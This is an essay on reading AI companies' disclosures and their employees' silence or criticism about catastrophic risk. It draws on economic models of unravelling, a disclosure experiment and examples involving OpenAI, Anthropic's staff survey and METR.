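Economists have a theory of when silence should count as bad news, but it applies better to companies than to their employees. Suppose five companies have each asked their staff about a risk, and the average answers are 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The companies can keep the results secret but can't lie about them. If all five stay silent, outsiders will assume each one's figure is about 10%, so the three with figures of 10% or less publish them. Outsiders then assume that a silent company's figure is 17.5%, so the company at 15% publishes too. Only the company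 at 20% has nothing to gain by publishing, so outsiders can infer its figure from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains that unravelling can break down when outsiders don't know whether the company has the information. A company that hides an alarming staff survey looks the same as one that never ran one, so it can stay quiet without admitting anything. A rule that every large developer must survey its staff by a fixed date would prevent this. METR's advance notice that it was reviewing Anthropic's risk report had a similar effect.

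Outsiders also have to be suspicious enough when a company withholds information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders could disclose or withhold what they knew. The senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately. Investors and voters get little feedback about catastrophic risk, so a company may be able to keep a survey with bad results secret without arousing much suspicion.

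An employee's silence is much harder to interpret, because outsiders don't know what she has seen, whether she has a view or what she would lose by speaking.

### The case against discounting

An outsider who judges companies by how many of their employees criticize them publicly can end up penalizing a company for letting employees speak. Suppose 10 of one company's 20 dissenters speak publicly, while only 2 of another's 60 do. A regulator who relies on the number of public critics will trust the second company more, although it has three times as many dissenters. Managers at the first company will notice that the easiest way to improve its reputation is to keep its employees quiet.

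If outsiders had treated every post like Tomek Korbak's criticism of OpenAI as a mark against the company, its managers would have had a reason to forbid such posts.

Dividing the number of critics by *s*, the share of dissenters who speak up, corrects for hidden dissent in principle, but it gives the outsider too much freedom in choosing *s*. Someone hostile to a company can turn one critic into a hundred by assuming that only one dissenter in a hundred speaks up. And if the OpenAI employee who thought most of his colleagues were unworried was right, a low *s* would have counted dissenters who didn't exist. Anyone who makes this adjustment should state what value of *s* they used and why.

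An outsider does better to judge a company's openness separately from the risk. Anthropic published the original answers to its survey of 16 employees, which helped critics show that its summary of the survey was inaccurate. A company that never asks its staff, or never publishes their answers, avoids such criticism. A regulator could give Anthropic credit for publishing the answers and still raise her estimate of the risk because five of the 16 employees had at first given a worrying answer.
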